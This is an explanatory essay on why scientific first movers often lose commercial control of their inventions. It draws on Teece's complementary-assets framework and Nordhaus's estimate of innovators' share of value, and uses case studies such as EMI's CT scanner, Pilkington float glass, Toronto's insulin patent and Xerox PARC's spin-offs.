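# Why scientific first movers often lose commercial control of their breakthroughs

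## What "first mover" and "commercial control" mean

Organizations that make a technical breakthrough often see other firms earn most of the money from it or decide how people may use it. A standard example is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a picture of a slice through the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British music and electronics company EMI, developed it with £69,000 in total funding, and a London hospital first used it on a live patient in October 1971. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) describes it as possibly the greatest revolution in medical imaging since the discovery of X-rays. EMI took the scanner to the United States in 1973. According to the economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the company lost its lead in the market within six years and had left the business by the eighth.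 Other companies kept the market even though EMI had patents, a working product, roughly a thousand deliveries and a Nobel laureate in Hounsfield.

### First to make it work, first to sell it

Who counts as the loser depends on what "first" means. In *Innovation*, a guide to the research literature, Fagerberg (2003) distinguishes invention, the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, from innovation, its first commercialization. A gap of several decades between the two is not uncommon. Inventions can come from anywhere, including universities, but innovation happens mostly in firms because it requires combining production skills, market knowledge, a distribution system and money. Sometimes it also requires another invention. Leonardo da Vinci had fairly advanced ideas for an airplane, but they needed materials and above all an engine that did not yet exist.

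Leonardo's case also suggests that a bare idea is a weak claim to priority. It is more useful to define the scientific first mover as the first organization to make the breakthrough work. The first seller is the first organization to sell a product based on it. People call both "the first mover", often without saying which they mean. Lieberman and Montgomery therefore begin *First-mover/pioneer strategies* with the question "first mover in what?" The answer could be the technology, the product or the active development of a market. The standard definition in their field, business strategy, counts from the first commercial product, which leaves out a laboratory that had the breakthrough working years earlier.

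For the CT scanner, the verdict depends on who counts as the first mover. EMI was the first seller, and it lost. But in 1963 and 1964 the physicist Allan Cormack had published a method for calculating the inside of an object from radiation passed through it, and had tried it on a test object of aluminum and Lucite. Schulz and colleagues call this arguably the first experimental demonstration of computer-assisted tomography. Hospital physicists showed no interest. Cormack, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hounsfield, had no scanner business to lose, so if he counts as the first mover, the story is about a neglected scientist and hardly about competition. A group at Siemens started on the same problem in 1967, without knowing of Hounsfield's work, and gave up because the computers of the day could not produce images as sharp as radiologists expected. Siemens returned with its own scanner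 in 1974 and stayed in the market, so if that group counts among the inventors, at least one inventor did well. Similar disagreements, such as whether Xerox pioneered copiers, complicate the statistics on how pioneers fare.

The product also changes after its debut. Fagerberg quotes a 1986 paper by Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, who warned that later improvements to an invention may matter far more economically than its original form. EMI's first commercial scanner needed five minutes to scan two slices of a head, but within a few years several companies were scanning whole bodies in seconds. Some of what followers earn comes from their own work, so it would be wrong to count all of it as the first mover's loss.

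### Income and decision rights

"Losing" a breakthrough can mean losing the income from it (profits, royalties or the price of a sale) or losing decision rights, the power to decide how the technology develops, what it costs and who gets it when. Strictly speaking, commercial control means the decision rights. The two usually go together, since the firm that sells a product both sets the price and keeps the profit. A license or a sale can separate them, and there are inventors who kept both, only the income, only the decision rights, or neither.

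| | Kept substantial income | Lost or gave up most of the income |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept decision rights** | Pilkington, float glass | University of Toronto, insulin |
| **Lost decision rights** | Thorn EMI, CT patents | Bowmar, pocket calculator |

Pilkington, a British glassmaker, developed and patented float glass technology, which forms flat glass by spreading molten glass on a bath of molten metal. By 1994, when the U.S. Department of Justice brought the antitrust case *United States v. Pilkington plc and Pilkington Holdings Inc*, manufacturers used the technology for more than 90 percent of the glass in windows, windshields and mirrors. Pilkington licensed it to competitors for fees and attached conditions. Robert Litan, a Justice Department official, said in 1994 that licensees could not build plants outside their home territories or use new technology they had developed themselves,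 and that many could not freely export glass. The original patents had expired long before, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Settles Antitrust Suit With British Glass Company*, and Pilkington relied on trade secret claims and the license contracts. The settlement barred Pilkington from charging its American licensees for technology it had already disclosed to them, or limiting where they built plants that used it. This is a prosecutor's account, and Pilkington denied any unlawful conduct. Even so, Pilkington could still restrict where its competitors built plants decades after the invention, which is about as much commercial control as an inventor can keep.

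The University of Toronto wanted control over how insulin was made and sold, but took little of the money. After its researchers treated a dying diabetic boy with a pancreas extract in January 1922, they patented insulin, with the declared purpose of preventing a monopoly, and gave the rights to the university. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) describes how a special committee then used the licenses to regulate production, quality and price, and charged a 5 percent royalty that went to research. The American drug company Eli Lilly got an exclusive license, but only for a trial period. From 1924 the committee licensed several American firms, according to the University of Toronto's *A Relentless Pace*.

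Toronto's control over those decisions depended on what it had patented. A patent on the manufacturing process alone would have let a chemist with a better process work around it, whereas a patent on the substance also covered later processes. John Murlin of the University of Rochester wanted to make a pancreatic extract with an industrial partner and knew he would need Toronto's permission, so he attacked the patent, arguing that nature, not Toronto, had invented the substance.

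EMI was, unexpectedly, among the first movers that kept some income. It merged into Thorn EMI in 1979 and sold the scanner business in April 1980, but the new company kept the main patents. It eventually licensed them to every CT manufacturer and earned many tens of millions of pounds, by Schulz and colleagues' estimate. General Electric, Siemens and the other remaining makers decided what a scanner would do and what it would cost. "Kept income" here means only that EMI received a real share of the profits, which was still far from the largest.

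According to Teece, the Bowmar Instrument Corporation introduced the pocket calculator but could not withstand competition from Texas Instruments, Hewlett-Packard and others, and went out of business.

### What an inventor needs besides the idea

Know-how earns nothing until somebody makes a product, sells it and keeps it running. Teece calls the resources this requires complementary assets. They include factories, sales forces, repair services, brands and, for some technologies, data centers. Some are generic, so many suppliers offer them. A company with a new running shoe, for example, can hire an ordinary shoe factory and needs little special equipment beyond the molds for the soles. A specialized asset is fitted to one technology and hard to replace. When Mazda introduced cars with a rotary engine, it needed repair shops equipped for that engine, and the shops needed Mazda's cars. Teece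 calls assets with this two-way dependence "cospecialized", but *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2016) includes these under "specialized", which is simpler and loses little.

The distinction affects bargaining because an inventor who dislikes one shoe factory's terms can go to another, but one who needs the only suitable sales network has to accept its owner's terms or build another network. Building one takes time and money that a rival may already have spent.

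Appropriability is how well an inventor can stop others from copying. Teece's example of strong protection is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. His example of almost none is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving certain planning problems, which anyone who has read it can use. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical devices fairly well, but competitors can get around many other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only where a firm can sell the product without revealing how it was made. Know-how that people can only pass on by showing each other is also hard to copy. Lieberman and Montgomery cite studies by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they had duplicated 60 percent of such innovations within four years.

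The first mover's competitors can be incumbents, fast followers or both. An incumbent is a firm already established in the market that the breakthrough enters. A fast follower enters soon after the first mover and uses what the first mover has revealed about the technology or about what customers will pay for. Siemens was both in 1974, because it had long made X-ray equipment and had a head scanner on the market soon after EMI. There is no agreed limit on how soon a fast follower must enter, and Lieberman and Montgomery concede that such labels are often somewhat arbitrary.

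Safety culture means the shared habits, priorities and powers that determine whether an organization accepts expense or delay to avoid harm. It is linked to commercial control mostly through decision rights. Insulin was effective but dangerous, and the University of Toronto could insist on quality standards because no manufacturer could lawfully sell insulin without its license. A royalty alone would have funded research but given the university no say over the quality of the drug.

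### How much of the value innovators keep

The best-known figure on the income side comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value their innovations create for society. Schumpeterian profits, named after Joseph Schumpeter, the theorist of entrepreneurship, are the profits above a normal return on capital that a firm earns because it has innovated.

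Nordhaus based the estimate on totals for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, not on the fortunes of individual inventors. When an innovation lowers the cost of making something, producers can leave the price unchanged and keep the saving, or competition can force them to pass it on to buyers. Comparing productivity growth with profits and prices gives an idea of how the gains were split. Nordhaus estimated that producers initially keep about 7 percent of the gains and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others catch up, while society continues to benefit from the lower cost.

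A simplified calculation shows how these numbers lead to 2 percent. Suppose an innovation saves society the same amount every year, and *r* is the rate at which we discount future years. If the innovator's share starts at *a* and shrinks at rate *d*, the innovator's part of the total value is

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*).

If *a* is 7 percent, *d* is 20 percent and the discount rate is 9 percent, values chosen here for illustration, the result is about 2.2 percent. Most of the drop from 7 percent comes from the erosion, so an inventor who could slow imitation would gain a good deal even without a larger initial share.

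Nordhaus concluded that most of the other 98 percent went to consumers through lower prices. His estimate uses totals for the whole business sector, so it combines the profits of a first mover with those of the company that copied it and can't show how the two divided them. Both companies can earn low profits. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel expect customers to get most of the value whenever an invention is easy to copy and needs only generic assets, as with a better mousetrap. The estimate is also an average over a whole economy and half a century, and it doesn't measure who held the decision rights.

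The share that inventors keep probably varies with the kind of technology. In *Profiting from enabling technologies?*, Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021) argue that inventors keep even less when a technology is useful in many industries, as some artificial intelligence algorithms are. The inventor would need complementary assets in each of those industries, and it is hard to write patent claims for uses that nobody has thought of yet. The paper's example is Echelon, a Silicon Valley company that launched a general networking system for automated equipment in 1990. Tens of millions of devices came to use its standards, yet the company sold for $45 million in 2018.

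There are several possible explanations for why Bowmar lost everything while Pilkington dictated terms for decades. One is that control goes to whoever owns the specialized assets, regardless of who had the idea. Another is that the inventors' own organizations misjudged or neglected what they had. Some inventors also choose to give up control because a buyer or partner offers money or reach that they lack. In other cases, a government determines who gets control through patents, antitrust suits or purchasing rules. A skeptic may doubt that there is much of a pattern, since a spectacular loss makes a better story than a first mover that simply prospered. Several of these explanations can apply to a single case. For EMI, Schulz and colleagues mention product delays and management changes, as well as American guidelines that cut hospitals' scanner purchases just as competition was growing.

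## The view that control goes to whoever owns production and sales

An inventor who can't prevent copying and needs another company's factories or sales force to reach customers should expect that company to get most of the profit. Teece first published this argument in 1986, and it is still the standard explanation in business research for why others so often profit from an inventor's breakthrough. The argument is about profit, so it applies to commercial control only insofar as profit and control go to the same company.

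### How the argument works

The argument starts with how easily others can copy the invention. Strong protection helps mostly by giving the inventor time to fix a poor first design, and to build or buy a sales network before an imitator arrives. Some well-protected inventors never need to own production or sales. Universal Oil Products, a research company that developed refining processes, could live by licensing them. Many petrochemical processes also depend on a catalyst whose physical structure matters, and a licensee can't learn how to make the catalyst by analyzing it. The licensee has to keep buying it from the inventor, who can stop deliveries if the licensee breaks the contract. But Teece regards protection this strong as the exception, and most of his argument is about inventors who lack it.

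On this view, a lot depends on whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, the version of a product that most makers and buyers treat as standard. The Model T was the dominant design in cars, and the Douglas DC-3 in aircraft. Factories and sales networks matter less before a dominant design emerges, because sales are small and few firms will pay for machinery built around a version that may disappear, as the steam car did. The danger at this stage is that an imitator's modified version becomes the standard. Inventors should therefore keep the design flexible and stay close to their customers. This is hard when a single prototype is very expensive, as it is for an airliner.

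Once one design becomes standard, firms compete on price. Volumes rise, and it becomes worthwhile to invest in specialized plants and distribution. Generic equipment gives nobody an advantage, so the advantage shifts to the owners of specialized assets. Heart pacemakers, for example, were easy to imitate, and success soon depended on access to specialized marketing. RCA did most of the work on color television, but neither RCA nor its American licensees could manufacture sets competitively, which is one reason American companies missed most of the profits. If one incumbent owns the only suitable assets and anyone can copy the invention, the inventor could in theory earn nothing.

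The inventor then has to choose between building the missing assets, buying them, and contracting with a company that already has them. A contract costs less up front, and it works well if the invention is hard to copy and several suppliers could do the job. It is riskier when the assets are specialized, because the supplier must invest in equipment that will be worthless if the product fails, so it may refuse or want guarantees. When Apple wanted parts from Canon's copiers for its LaserWriter printer, it had to commit to buying a certain number of them. A supplier that already has the factory can also become a competitor once it learns how the product works.

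Ownership avoids these problems but takes money and time. In Teece's view, a contract is enough if the invention is well protected and suppliers compete to provide what it needs. If copying is easy and a specialized asset is critical, the inventor should own the asset, or take a minority stake if cash is short. But if imitators can get the asset faster or more cheaply, the inventor has to take the best contract on offer, and may lose even after making the right decisions. This is also why a large company with mediocre technology often outlasts a small inventive one. The large company is more likely to own the assets already when the new product arrives.

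### Dividing a product worth 100

A bargaining example shows how much copying and distribution each matter. Suppose an inventor needs a distributor for a new product that would earn 100 after the costs of making and selling it.

In the best case for the inventor, copying is impossible and many distributors could do the job. If one asks for 20, another will offer to do it for 15, and so on until the winner earns barely more than it could have made on other work and the inventor keeps nearly 100.

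Suppose copying is still impossible but only one distributor can reach the customers. If the inventor and the distributor fail to agree, the product never gets to market and both earn 0. An agreement therefore creates a gain of 100, and if they split it equally, the inventor keeps 50.

Finally, suppose the only distributor could also copy the product and earn 80 alone, perhaps because its copy would be slightly worse or later. Without an agreement, the distributor earns 80 and the inventor 0. An agreement adds only 100 − 80 = 20. If they split this gain equally, the distributor ends up with 80 + 10 = 90 and the inventor with 10.

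The last two cases follow the same formula. If the inventor could earn *i* without a deal and the distributor could earn *d*, the inventor's share is

*i* + (100 − *i* − *d*) / 2.

Under the formula, an inventor can also gain from being able to build a sales network without actually building one. If copying is impossible and the inventor could set up its own network at a cost of 40, *i* rises to 60, and its share of a deal with the single distributor rises from 50 to 60 + 20 = 80. In this example, a patent that prevents copying is worth 40 to the inventor, the difference between 10 and 50, although it doesn't help sell the product.

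The equal split is an assumption. Under another common bargaining rule, the amount the distributor could earn alone only sets a minimum for its share, and the inventor in the third case would get 20 instead of 10. The inventor would still lose most of the income, and a distributor who could earn 80 alone is also well placed to insist on setting the price.

### EMI and General Electric

EMI's CT scanner is the main case for this view. Hounsfield had worked on radar and computers at EMI before he wondered, in 1967, whether he could calculate the contents of a closed box from readings taken through it in many directions. He first tested the idea by hand, recovering a grid of nine numbers from the sums of its rows, columns and diagonals. His first test machine used parts of an old lathe and took nine days to complete a scan. Early in 1970 he and a colleague visited leading radiologists, who discouraged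 them because the machine would cost far more than ordinary X-ray equipment and produce blurrier pictures. Schulz and colleagues report that one early estimate put the world market at 12 machines. Opinion changed in May 1972, after Hounsfield and a British neuroradiologist presented scans of patients during a lunch hour at a course in New York. By December, American buyers were paying nonrefundable deposits of $100,000.

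In the four years after EMI entered the American market, that market grew about fiftyfold and EMI's share of it fell by more than half. These figures come from Mitchell's (1991) *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, a case study based on public sources and interviews with employees of EMI and its competitors.

| Share of the U.S. CT market (%) | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
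| EMI | 100 | 98 | 71 | 37 | 41 |
| Technicare | 0 | 0 | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| General Electric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| All others | 0 | 2 | 17 | 14 | 22 |
| Total U.S. sales ($ million) | 7 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 360 |

Technicare, an American maker of nuclear imaging equipment, took the lead from EMI in 1976. EMI regained it in 1977 and lost it for good in 1978. Teece's chapter describes EMI as losing its leadership within six years, which makes the decline sound steadier than it was.

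A scanner was far more complicated than hospitals' usual equipment. Buyers needed training and quick repairs, and the manufacturer had to provide both itself because independent repair firms rarely understood such a new machine. Service contracts often earned more than the sale. At the end of 1974, EMI had five people for sales and service in the United States. It also could not build scanners fast enough to meet demand. Its order backlog soon exceeded a year, and its American assembly plant began operating only in late 1976. In continental Europe and Japan, it relied on X-ray companies to sell its machines.

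General Electric (GE) had none of these problems. It had sold X-ray equipment since the 1890s and had the largest direct sales network in American radiology. Some hospitals bought nearly all their X-ray equipment from it. By late 1977, hospitals had become wary of newcomers, because several had left the market, leaving customers with machines that nobody could fix. GE also benefited because radiologists soon claimed the scanner from neurosurgeons, who had been the first doctors to find a use for CT. A manufacturer usually needed a separate sales network for each medical specialty, so if the neurosurgeons had kept the scanner, GE's contacts among radiologists would probably have been worth much less.

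EMI's medical electronics division went from a profit of $29.1 million in fiscal 1977 to a loss of $28.7 million the next year and almost as much the year after. These figures come from *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1981), a report by the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). After EMI merged with Thorn, GE was to buy the whole scanner business, but the Justice Department indicated that the purchase would probably violate antitrust law. GE therefore took most of the operations outside the United States and, by Schulz and colleagues' account, the American parts and service business. In May 1980, EMI had still made 551 of the 1,471 scanners in use in the United States, more than any other company, but it was selling hardly any new ones. Estimated worldwide sales for 1979 were $100 million for GE and $15 million for EMI.

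### Other explanations for EMI's loss

Better machines explain much of what happened up to 1978. CT scanners went through four generations in five years, each introduced by a different competitor. EMI's original design moved a narrow beam across the head, turned it slightly and repeated. Technicare's body scanner had better software and sharper images, and GE's used a wide, fan-shaped beam that rotated without stopping. OTA attributed GE's gains in 1977 to this new machine. Technicare's market share is evidence against the view that sales networks decide control. In 1976 it held 46 percent of the market, while GE, with the best network in the country, had 3 percent. Teece counts Technicare among the companies that already had what a scanner business needed. But its experience was in nuclear imaging, and Mitchell found that it struggled to win over the hospitals that bought conventional X-ray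 equipment, which were now buying most of the scanners.

Machine quality explains EMI's eventual exit from the scanner business less well. EMI's last scanner, the 7070, took three seconds to scan and produced finer detail than its rivals, according to JIRA's *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*, a history supplied by a company that former EMI engineers founded. EMI booked more than 80 orders within a year. It still gave up, and the engineers blame GE's marketing, heavy discounts and existing position in hospitals, along with EMI's own lack of money. When EMI offered to pay hospitals' costs if they canceled, most insisted on getting the machine, and EMI shipped 43. The hospitals' insistence is fairly good evidence that the 7070 was a good design, even though the engineers had every reason to praise their own work.

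GE's own machine had a serious flaw at first: small errors in its detectors produced rings in the image. Many experts predicted that nobody would ever solve the problem, and several competitors switched to a design that avoided it. Walter Robb, the head of GE's medical business, stayed with the original design, and his engineers fixed the flaw in the next model. GE's sales network let the company enter late, sell a flawed machine for a while and still have customers when the better one was ready, but it did not solve the technical problem.

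The best evidence for the importance of existing assets is which companies stayed in the scanner business. Schulz and colleagues list the companies that sold scanners in the first ten years. By their dates, at least seven of the eight that already had imaging businesses were still in the scanner business after 1986. Of the roughly dozen from outside conventional medical imaging, only Imatron, which made a specialized heart scanner, was. Some of the outsiders that left had remarkable technology. American Science and Engineering introduced the design without rings and delivered 5 scanners. Varian was the first to sell a scanner that could rotate continuously, and delivered 45. Lack of money doesn't explain all the exits, since the drug company Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, which bought Technicare in 1978, had plenty of money and also left.

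Manufacturers themselves blamed the government. Many states began requiring hospitals to get approval for expensive equipment, and in 1977 Joseph Califano, the U.S. health secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that not every hospital needed a CT scanner. New federal guidelines took effect in March 1978. American installations fell from about 480 in 1977 to 270 in 1978. However, the closing chapter of OTA's report, *Summary and Conclusions*, found no good evidence of how much the rules had mattered. Installations had begun to slow before the guidelines existed, the guidelines were only advisory, and the market may have been filling up, since more than 80 percent of the largest hospitals had a scanner by 1980.

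Regulation is an even weaker explanation for EMI's loss of market share. Its share fell by about half in 1976, when American scanner sales doubled. The rules also applied to every manufacturer. They may well have hastened EMI's exit, because a company short of money is less likely to survive a few lean years, and GE and Siemens gained share as the market tightened.

Critics of EMI's management have a stronger case. EMI had no experience with medical equipment, yet it set up full-scale manufacturing in the United States without a local partner. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* (2004) reports that the directors apparently never approved this decision, and that the medical business went for a while without a full-time head. The former engineers describe British managers who would not tell their American colleagues the mathematics needed to compute an image, until one of the Americans worked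 it out from the software. Later the British laboratory started a competing scanner project, and a redesign to keep British parts in the 7070 delayed it by nine months. The account is not entirely reliable, since it repeats the story that profits from the Beatles' records paid for the first scanner, which AuntMinnieEurope's *40 years of CT* calls an urban legend.

Bad management and missing assets are hard to separate here, because many of the mistakes EMI's managers made concerned the assets. Teece thinks they were slow to see how much training and service mattered, and that they could probably have formed a partnership with a company like Siemens. It isn't clear that such a partnership would have kept the scanner under EMI's control, because Siemens could build scanners itself. That puts Siemens in a similar position to the distributor in the example who can earn 80 alone. EMI's partner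 in Japan was Toshiba, which sold EMI's scanners and had a license to manufacture them. By early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own system from the licensed design.

EMI's patents also complicate the story. At first they seemed useless, since most competitors ignored them and hoped that a court would declare them invalid or that EMI would settle. EMI sued, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $15 million to end the case against Technicare. GE settled its case as part of the purchase, and the royalties mentioned earlier followed. So EMI could protect its invention better than Teece's account suggests, but only slowly, because patent lawsuits usually take years. EMI's share of the American market had dropped from 98 to 37 percent in two years.

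The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one usually made. Rival designs ended EMI's early dominance, and the company's divided management made its response slow and expensive. Sales and service networks best explain why the old X-ray manufacturers eventually came out ahead, including some that had been late and not very inventive.

### RC Cola and the Comet

Royal Crown, a small American beverage company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell a diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola followed almost immediately, and Royal Crown gained little from either idea. This example fits the argument almost perfectly, since anyone could copy the products and the two larger companies had the brands and the distribution. It is less useful as evidence about scientific breakthroughs, because selling cola in a can required little if any new science.

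The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in commercial service. Teece presents it as another first seller that failed to use its lead over Boeing's 707. That lead was closer to six years than the roughly two he gives, since the Comet entered service in 1952 and the 707 in 1958. The Comet failed because of its design. Several aircraft broke up in flight, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. De Havilland had already committed itself to production, its reputation suffered, and it could not switch to the kind of jet that Boeing made standard, so Douglas took second place behind Boeing.

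The Comet therefore fits the part of the framework about dominant designs and is a good example of the risk of committing to a design early when prototypes are expensive. But the claim that control goes to whoever owns production and sales is mostly wrong for the Comet. De Havilland had a factory and had found airlines willing to buy, and Boeing did not win by copying the Comet and selling it through a better network. A framework with several factors can explain almost any loss after the fact, because if the inventor had the assets, the loss can be attributed to the wrong design or weak protection. The claim about assets is useful only if cases like this one can count against it.

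### When new technology makes the old assets worthless

This view is weakest when a breakthrough destroys the value of the assets that are supposed to give their owners control. For example, a network of repair shops for steam cars was no advantage once drivers had switched to internal combustion engines.

Typesetting machines are a good test because their technology changed completely several times. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the industry from 1886 to 1990, combining statistics with a history of the companies and their products. The early machines cast type from molten metal. Photographic typesetting replaced them, followed by digital machines that formed letters on a cathode-ray tube and then by machines that used lasers. Established companies often invested heavily in the new technology but still built inferior versions of it. Tripsas looks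 at what else they owned to explain why some of them survived anyway.

Mergenthaler Linotype, whose first metal-casting machine began running at a New York newspaper in 1886, is the best-known survivor. Its experience with molten metal was of little use in a photographic machine, but its library of typefaces kept its value. Printers wanted to keep using the typefaces their customers knew, and only Mergenthaler could supply the originals. A newcomer with a faster machine still had to offer comparable typefaces. Even an inferior machine from Mergenthaler could therefore sell well enough for the company to catch up, much as GE's flawed scanner did.

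Something similar happened across medical imaging. Mitchell describes how ultrasound and nuclear imaging opened the industry to many new companies, so that by the mid-1970s more than 100 manufacturers were selling imaging equipment in the United States. Yet in 1977 five long-established X-ray equipment groups still had about 70 percent of the American market outside CT. They were often late to new fields. GE began making nuclear imaging equipment by buying an innovative but financially weak company, and Philips bought its way into ultrasound in 1976. Siemens sold other companies' inventions alongside its own. A good sales force kept its value because the same hospitals were buying the machines, often through the same departments, even though the technology had changed a great deal.

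New technology can also weaken a company's hold on distribution while leaving its knowledge valuable. The American television networks NBC, CBS and ABC still knew how to make popular programs after cable and satellite arrived. But they lost much of the advantage of reaching viewers through local broadcast stations, because newcomers could now reach those viewers without them. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) conclude that when radically new technology threatens to replace incumbents' manufacturing, distribution and sales, the incumbents do best to cooperate with each other against the new entrants. This suggests that owning the old assets is not enough in such cases.

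Old assets can even hold a company back. *The Other Disruption* (2017) argues that only newer entrants such as Samsung could seriously challenge the iPhone, because they weren't tied to an existing way of making phones.

For an incumbent, then, having specialized assets matters less than whether customers will still need them after the breakthrough. With typefaces, this is easy to judge in hindsight but was harder to predict. Anyone who uses this view to make predictions should say, before the outcome is known, which assets will keep their value. Otherwise, they can call whatever assets the winner owned the right ones, which doesn't explain why it won.

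### Platforms and technologies with many uses

The 1986 argument concerned a single product that is ready to sell. Digital products often depend on many other companies' products, so Teece has revised the framework twice. In 2006, he gave more weight to products that combine several inventions and to network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) gives a larger role to platforms, such as operating systems, on which other companies build their own products.

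The owner of a platform needs many complementary products but can't make them all. It also doesn't want to depend on one supplier's hit game or essential program, since that supplier would become a bottleneck and could demand a large share of the profits. An open platform avoids this by attracting many competing suppliers. In terms of the earlier example, the owner is trying to replace the single distributor with many.

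IBM's personal computer shows how this can succeed and fail at once. Its technology was ordinary when it was introduced in 1981, but IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and it published the technical information other companies needed to write programs and build accessories for it. By mid-1983 at least 3,000 such products were available, and IBM did not depend on any one of them. However, the computer used Intel's processor and Microsoft's operating system, and both companies could also supply makers of compatible computers.

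In the 1980s Teece treated the IBM PC as the prime example of brand and distribution beating better technology, and suggested that IBM might have eclipsed Apple for good. He noticed that makers of compatible machines were taking some of the market, but thought this did not affect the lesson. Their gains look more important now, because customers came to care more about whether a computer could run Microsoft's system than whether IBM had made it. The assets that seemed to matter in 1981 were IBM's, but those that its suppliers owned turned out to matter more. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

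The 2018 revision also covers "enabling technologies", which are useful in many industries and keep improving. Teece includes artificial intelligence among them. Owning assets in every industry at once is difficult, as with Echelon. Gambardella and colleagues point out that a general version of a technology also costs more to design and usually fits each use less well than a specialized one. A laser suitable for both industrial drilling and skin treatment will probably do each job less well, and buyers will pay less for it.

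The paper also compares the framework with data on real inventions, drawn from a survey of inventors with European patent applications from 2003 to 2005 and from other information about the patents, industries and legal systems. For inventions with a narrow use, the data showed the pattern the 1986 argument predicts. For enabling technologies, the results were more varied. Data on how companies commercialize inventions were too limited for a full test, so the paper presents the results as illustrative. They suggest that the original argument is a better guide to machines like the CT scanner than to technologies that many industries can use.

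## The view that inventors fail through their own organizations

In the 1970s Xerox had nearly everything EMI lacked. It built its own office machines, sold and repaired them with its own staff, and financed its customers' purchases. Its researchers made the first computer that closely resembles the ones people use today. Yet other companies earned most of the money from personal computing and decided how it developed. A shortage of factories or salespeople can't explain such a loss, so many writers blame the inventor's own organization. They argue that its managers either didn't understand what they had or had reasons to prefer the old business.

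### Xerox's copiers and computers

Xerox became rich by selling a machine that better-known companies had turned down. In the late 1950s, when Xerox was a small firm called Haloid, a typical office copier cost $300 and needed special paper. Its maker earned most of the profit from that paper. Haloid's Model 914 used plain paper but cost about $2,000 to build. Kodak, General Electric and IBM declined to market it. IBM's consultants thought few offices would pay thousands of dollars to make a few hundred copies a month.

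Haloid therefore leased the machine for $95 a month, including 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each additional copy. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day, which came to about $1,600 a month, assuming 20 working days. By 1972 the company's annual revenue had grown from $30 million to $2.5 billion. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, argue that this success shaped how Xerox's managers judged later inventions. The managers looked for expensive, complete systems that their own sales force could place with large organizations.

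Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. By 1973 its researchers had built the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse and a graphical interface, which let people point at things on a screen instead of typing commands. Ethernet, another PARC invention, connected the Altos to each other and to laser printers. The mouse came from earlier work elsewhere, but PARC was the first to make the whole combination work. Xerox used Altos in its own offices but never brought the machine to market.

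Xerox began selling the Star, a successor to the Alto, in 1981. One Star cost $16,995, and a system for three users, with the network and a shared printer, cost more than $100,000. Customers could not add other companies' equipment or software. IBM introduced its much cheaper personal computer the same year and encouraged other firms to write programs for it. Steve Jobs and a group of Apple engineers had visited PARC, Xerox's research center, in 1979, and in 1984 Apple released the Macintosh, which had a graphical interface and cost $2,495. Some PARC researchers also moved to the companies that would dominate personal computing. Larry Tesler went to Apple in 1980, and Charles Simonyi, who had worked on the Alto's word processor, went to Microsoft in 1981 and led the development of Word.

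The laser printer is an exception. Xerox introduced a high-speed model in 1977 and built a large, profitable business on it. The printer was a big machine for customers who printed a great deal, so Xerox could sell and service it much as it did its copiers. Xerox's managers could evidently recognize a valuable PARC invention when it suited their existing business.

### The companies that left Xerox

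Other PARC researchers left to start their own companies. Thirty-five companies spun off from Xerox's laboratories, with technology developed there, in the two decades from 1979. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe six of them, chosen to show a range of approaches and results.

| Company and year founded | Technology from Xerox | What it sold, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com, 1979 | Ethernet | Add-on cards for IBM PCs, through independent resellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
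| Metaphor, 1982 | Graphical database searches | Complete systems, through its own sales force | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| Adobe, 1983 | Software that describes a page to a printer | Licenses to computer and printer makers | Worth more than $15 billion in June 2000 |
| SynOptics, 1985 | Faster Ethernet | Equipment that used customers' existing IBM wiring, mostly through resellers | Commercial success |
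| Documentum, 1990 | Document management | Software for customers' existing computers, at first largely through Xerox's sales force | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
| LiveWorks, 1992 | Electronic whiteboards | Complete systems, partly through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

The four successes sold products that worked with other companies' equipment, while the two failures sold complete systems, as Xerox did. Xerox was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, less than either 3Com or Adobe, although technology shares were then near the peak of a boom.

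Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, founded 3Com after losing patience with Xerox's indecision. Xerox licensed its four Ethernet patents to him for a single payment of $1,000. It charged so little because it wanted Ethernet to become a common standard, so that its printers and workstations could connect to Digital Equipment Corporation computers, which Xerox used heavily and many of its customers might own. Xerox's managers seem to have given little thought to other uses for Ethernet.

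Before founding Adobe, John Warnock and Charles Geschke spent more than a year trying to persuade Xerox to make its page-description software an open standard. The head of the printing division couldn't see how Xerox would earn anything by giving it away. Geschke recalled that Xerox's managers wanted an industry standard but also "wanted to control everything at the same time". After leaving Xerox, he and Warnock at first planned to sell complete publishing systems too. They changed their minds because Steve Jobs wanted only the software for Apple and a former teacher of Geschke's advised against building the whole system.

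The spin-offs are the best evidence against the idea that Xerox merely lacked the right assets. Its sales force may have been a poor fit for cheap office computers, but independent resellers were available to anyone. 3Com reached them after raising only $1 million in its first funding round. Xerox could have done the same at little cost.

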